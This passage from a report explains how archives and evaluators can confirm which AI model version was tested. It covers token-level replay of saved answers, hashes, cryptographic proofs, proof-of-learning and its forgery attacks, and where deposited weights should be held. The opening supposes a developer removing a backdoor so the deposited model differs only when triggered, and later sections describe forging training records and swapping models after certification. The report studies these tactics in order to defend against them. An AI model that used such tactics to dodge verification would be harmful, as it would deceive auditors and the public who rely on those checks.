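Comparing ordinary answers cannot reliably detect a small, targeted change to a model. If a developer removed a backdoor before depositing the model, the two versions could answer every normal question alike and differ only when somebody used the trigger. Only a hash recorded when the model was tested or released would expose the change.

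### Replaying the original test

After a public service has closed, an archive can still check the deposited model's answers against those the evaluator saved during the original test.

Asking the stored model the same questions again does not show whether it is the one tested, because a model can give different answers even with randomness turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and graphics processors may use a different order depending on how busy they are. These small differences can change a word, and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers.

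The method avoids this by checking the saved answer one token at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores before choosing the highest. If the evaluator recorded the seed for those numbers, a checker can reproduce them. The checker gives the stored model the original question and the saved answer up to a given point, adds the same random numbers to the model's scores, and compares the highest-scoring token with the next token in the saved answer.

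If the checker's top choice scores 7.31 and the saved token scores 7.30, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. A gap of 4 would suggest a different model or setting. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly, and most of the remaining gaps were small.

Karvonen and colleagues detected heavy compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which is only a few pages of text. Checking a saved answer is also faster than generating it, since the model can process all of the answer's tokens at once.

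The method was less reliable when the checker used a different type of graphics processor. For one of the three models, it failed to detect a small change in sampling temperature. An archive in 2036 will almost certainly use different hardware, so it will probably need more text and miss some small differences. The experiments covered compression and faulty settings but did not test a lightly retrained version of the same model.

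The evaluator must keep the answers and seeds. If the developer kept them, it could run the version it planned to deposit and present the results as those of the original test.

Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust either the hardware or a statistical threshold. A developer can publish a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, and then prove that the committed model produced a given answer. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how this is meant to stop a company from switching models after certification. But such proofs are extremely slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove each token for a model with 13 billion weights, or more than 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a lighter check, but the evidence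 that it can detect a substituted model comes from experiments with particular models.

### Records of how the developer trained the model

Another approach is to check where the deposited model came from. In the scheme introduced by *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training and records which data it used in between. A checker picks one interval, repeats the training from the weights saved at its start and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. Rounding makes an exact match impossible, so the checker accepts any result within a set distance.

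Attackers can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described how to invent a series of saved weights so close together that each step falls within the permitted error. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this worked only if the attacker could choose long intervals between saved weights, a choice that should belong to the checker. They then found attacks that needed less computation and worked more generally. To save time, the original scheme rechecked only the largest changes in the weights, so a forger could make those few steps genuine and invent the rest. Rechecking randomly chosen steps instead would prevent this, but forgers could still exploit the tolerance for rounding.

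These attacks mostly concern somebody who has stolen a finished model and wants to claim to have trained it. A developer making a deposit trained the model and has the true training record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) treats this as a separate problem, where the checker must establish that the developer reported the original record, not an edited one. The checker has an advantage because the developer must commit to a record before learning how anyone will check it. A developer could also timestamp the hash of each set of saved weights during training, before it knows which version might later embarrass it.

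In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the work by recording a short fingerprint of the weights at every training step and repeating only a few steps, chosen at random. This slowed training by at most 19 per cent for a model with two billion weights. The fast version depends on the developer being unable to forge or alter a program running on its own machine. That is a large assumption when the developer has a strong motive to do so and skilled staff. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, at least 500 times as many as the largest one tested.

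Even a perfect training record would not have shown which version of Llama 4 was tested, because Meta trained both versions and both could have had genuine records. Training records can show which family a deposited model belongs to and what data went into it, but an archive still needs a hash recorded during the test to identify which model in that family received the score.

### When the right model gives a different result

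A retest can give a different score from the original test even if the weights are identical or nearly so. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, or 57.4 per cent when they left out the answers their software could not read. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent. They also cite a published Llama score of 66.7 per cent, from a test that put five worked examples in each prompt. The choice of precision, prompt and scoring software can therefore change a score by several percentage points, which a later tester might mistake for tampering.

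Chance also makes scores harder to compare. If a model answers 60 per cent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The difference between that score and a score on 500 new questions of the same kind has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a gap of less than six points could be due to chance.

Rounding errors from changes in hardware and software can also be large enough to matter. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for one model, two legitimate programs running the same weights gave results that differed about as much as one program's results did with and without a form of compression. They therefore left one of the programs out of their main comparison.

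Missing tools are harder to correct for, because a retest of the weights alone may show much less ability than the original model had with its tools. A retest can also show more ability than anyone could have found in 2026, because testers in 2036 may have better prompts and tools. That result would show what the weights were capable of, but not that the developer knew about it or hid it.

The archive can make later disagreements easier to interpret by recording its own baseline on the day of deposit. It could run a few hundred fixed questions several times, on at least two types of hardware, and store the answers, the token scores and the range of results. A later tester would repeat those questions first. If the results fell within the stored range, the tester could be more confident that a surprising answer on a new test came from the model. The 2010 Vancouver samples provided the same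 kind of baseline for the salt measurements of the Sochi samples.

### Who should hold the model

The table compares four kinds of custodian by what each might have a reason to hide and how the weights might leak. It omits accidental file loss because that could happen with any of them.

| Custodian | What it could hide | What it might leak |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The version it actually released, or an embarrassing retest | Little more than it could already, since it holds the weights anyway |
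| A government institute | Faults in a model that its own government uses or promotes | Weights to foreign spies, or to its own country's security services |
| An independent organisation | Results that would upset the companies that fund it | Weights to thieves, if it cannot afford strong security |
| Five holders of key shares, any three of whom can open the file | A retest, if three refuse to cooperate | The model, if three conspire or somebody copies it during a test |

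Leaving the model with the developer protects it best from theft but offers the least protection against concealment. The Sochi laboratory, financed by the ministry whose athletes it tested, shows how badly such an arrangement can fail. A government institute can require developers to deposit a model, but it is poorly placed to judge one that its own government relies on.

Splitting the key among several holders protects against both theft of the model and blocked tests, and the number of shares required determines the balance between the two. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three holders to steal the model and three to block a test. With a threshold of two, it takes only two to steal the model but four to block a test. A high threshold is better for a model that would be very dangerous if stolen, and a low one is better when the developer is the main worry.

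Most models probably do not justify this much effort. For those, the developer could keep the weights while an outside body holds the hash from the original test, the saved answers and the baseline. The developer could still delete the model but could not easily substitute another.

### Developers' objections and the European rules

Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, explain that developers rarely hand over their most advanced models because the weights are a huge investment, contain valuable trade secrets, and may have dangerous uses. Evaluators who do get direct access tend to have close ties to the developer, often as employees.

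The security objection is strong against sending complete copies of a model to many outsiders, but weak against publishing a hash, saving test answers or running a retest inside an enclave. The trade-secret objection applies more widely, because an outsider who inspects the code that runs a model may learn how the model works. Part of the problem is engineering work, since Google's trial left some code uninspected because it would have taken too much work to rewrite. Developers could reduce that work by designing the code for inspection from the start.

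Some developers also restrict testing by contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that ban benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere banned it explicitly, while the others had broader clauses against building competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. Companies have a fair interest in stopping rivals from copying their products, but these clauses can also deter independent researchers who only want to check which model is running. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

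The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to deposit a model, and it does not make clear which version a safety report covers after the developer changes something. Abraham and Bucknall note that the European rules often use terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without defining them clearly. The Commission's guidelines set a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training. A new system prompt or safety filter uses almost no computing power but can change what the public is able to do with the model.

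They suggest requiring a full new evaluation when a model's abilities change beyond a set amount, updated documentation when its answers drift, and a logged disclosure whenever the developer changes a prompt, filter or tool. If each log entry also had to include the new files' hashes, an archive could work out which version the public was using on any given day.
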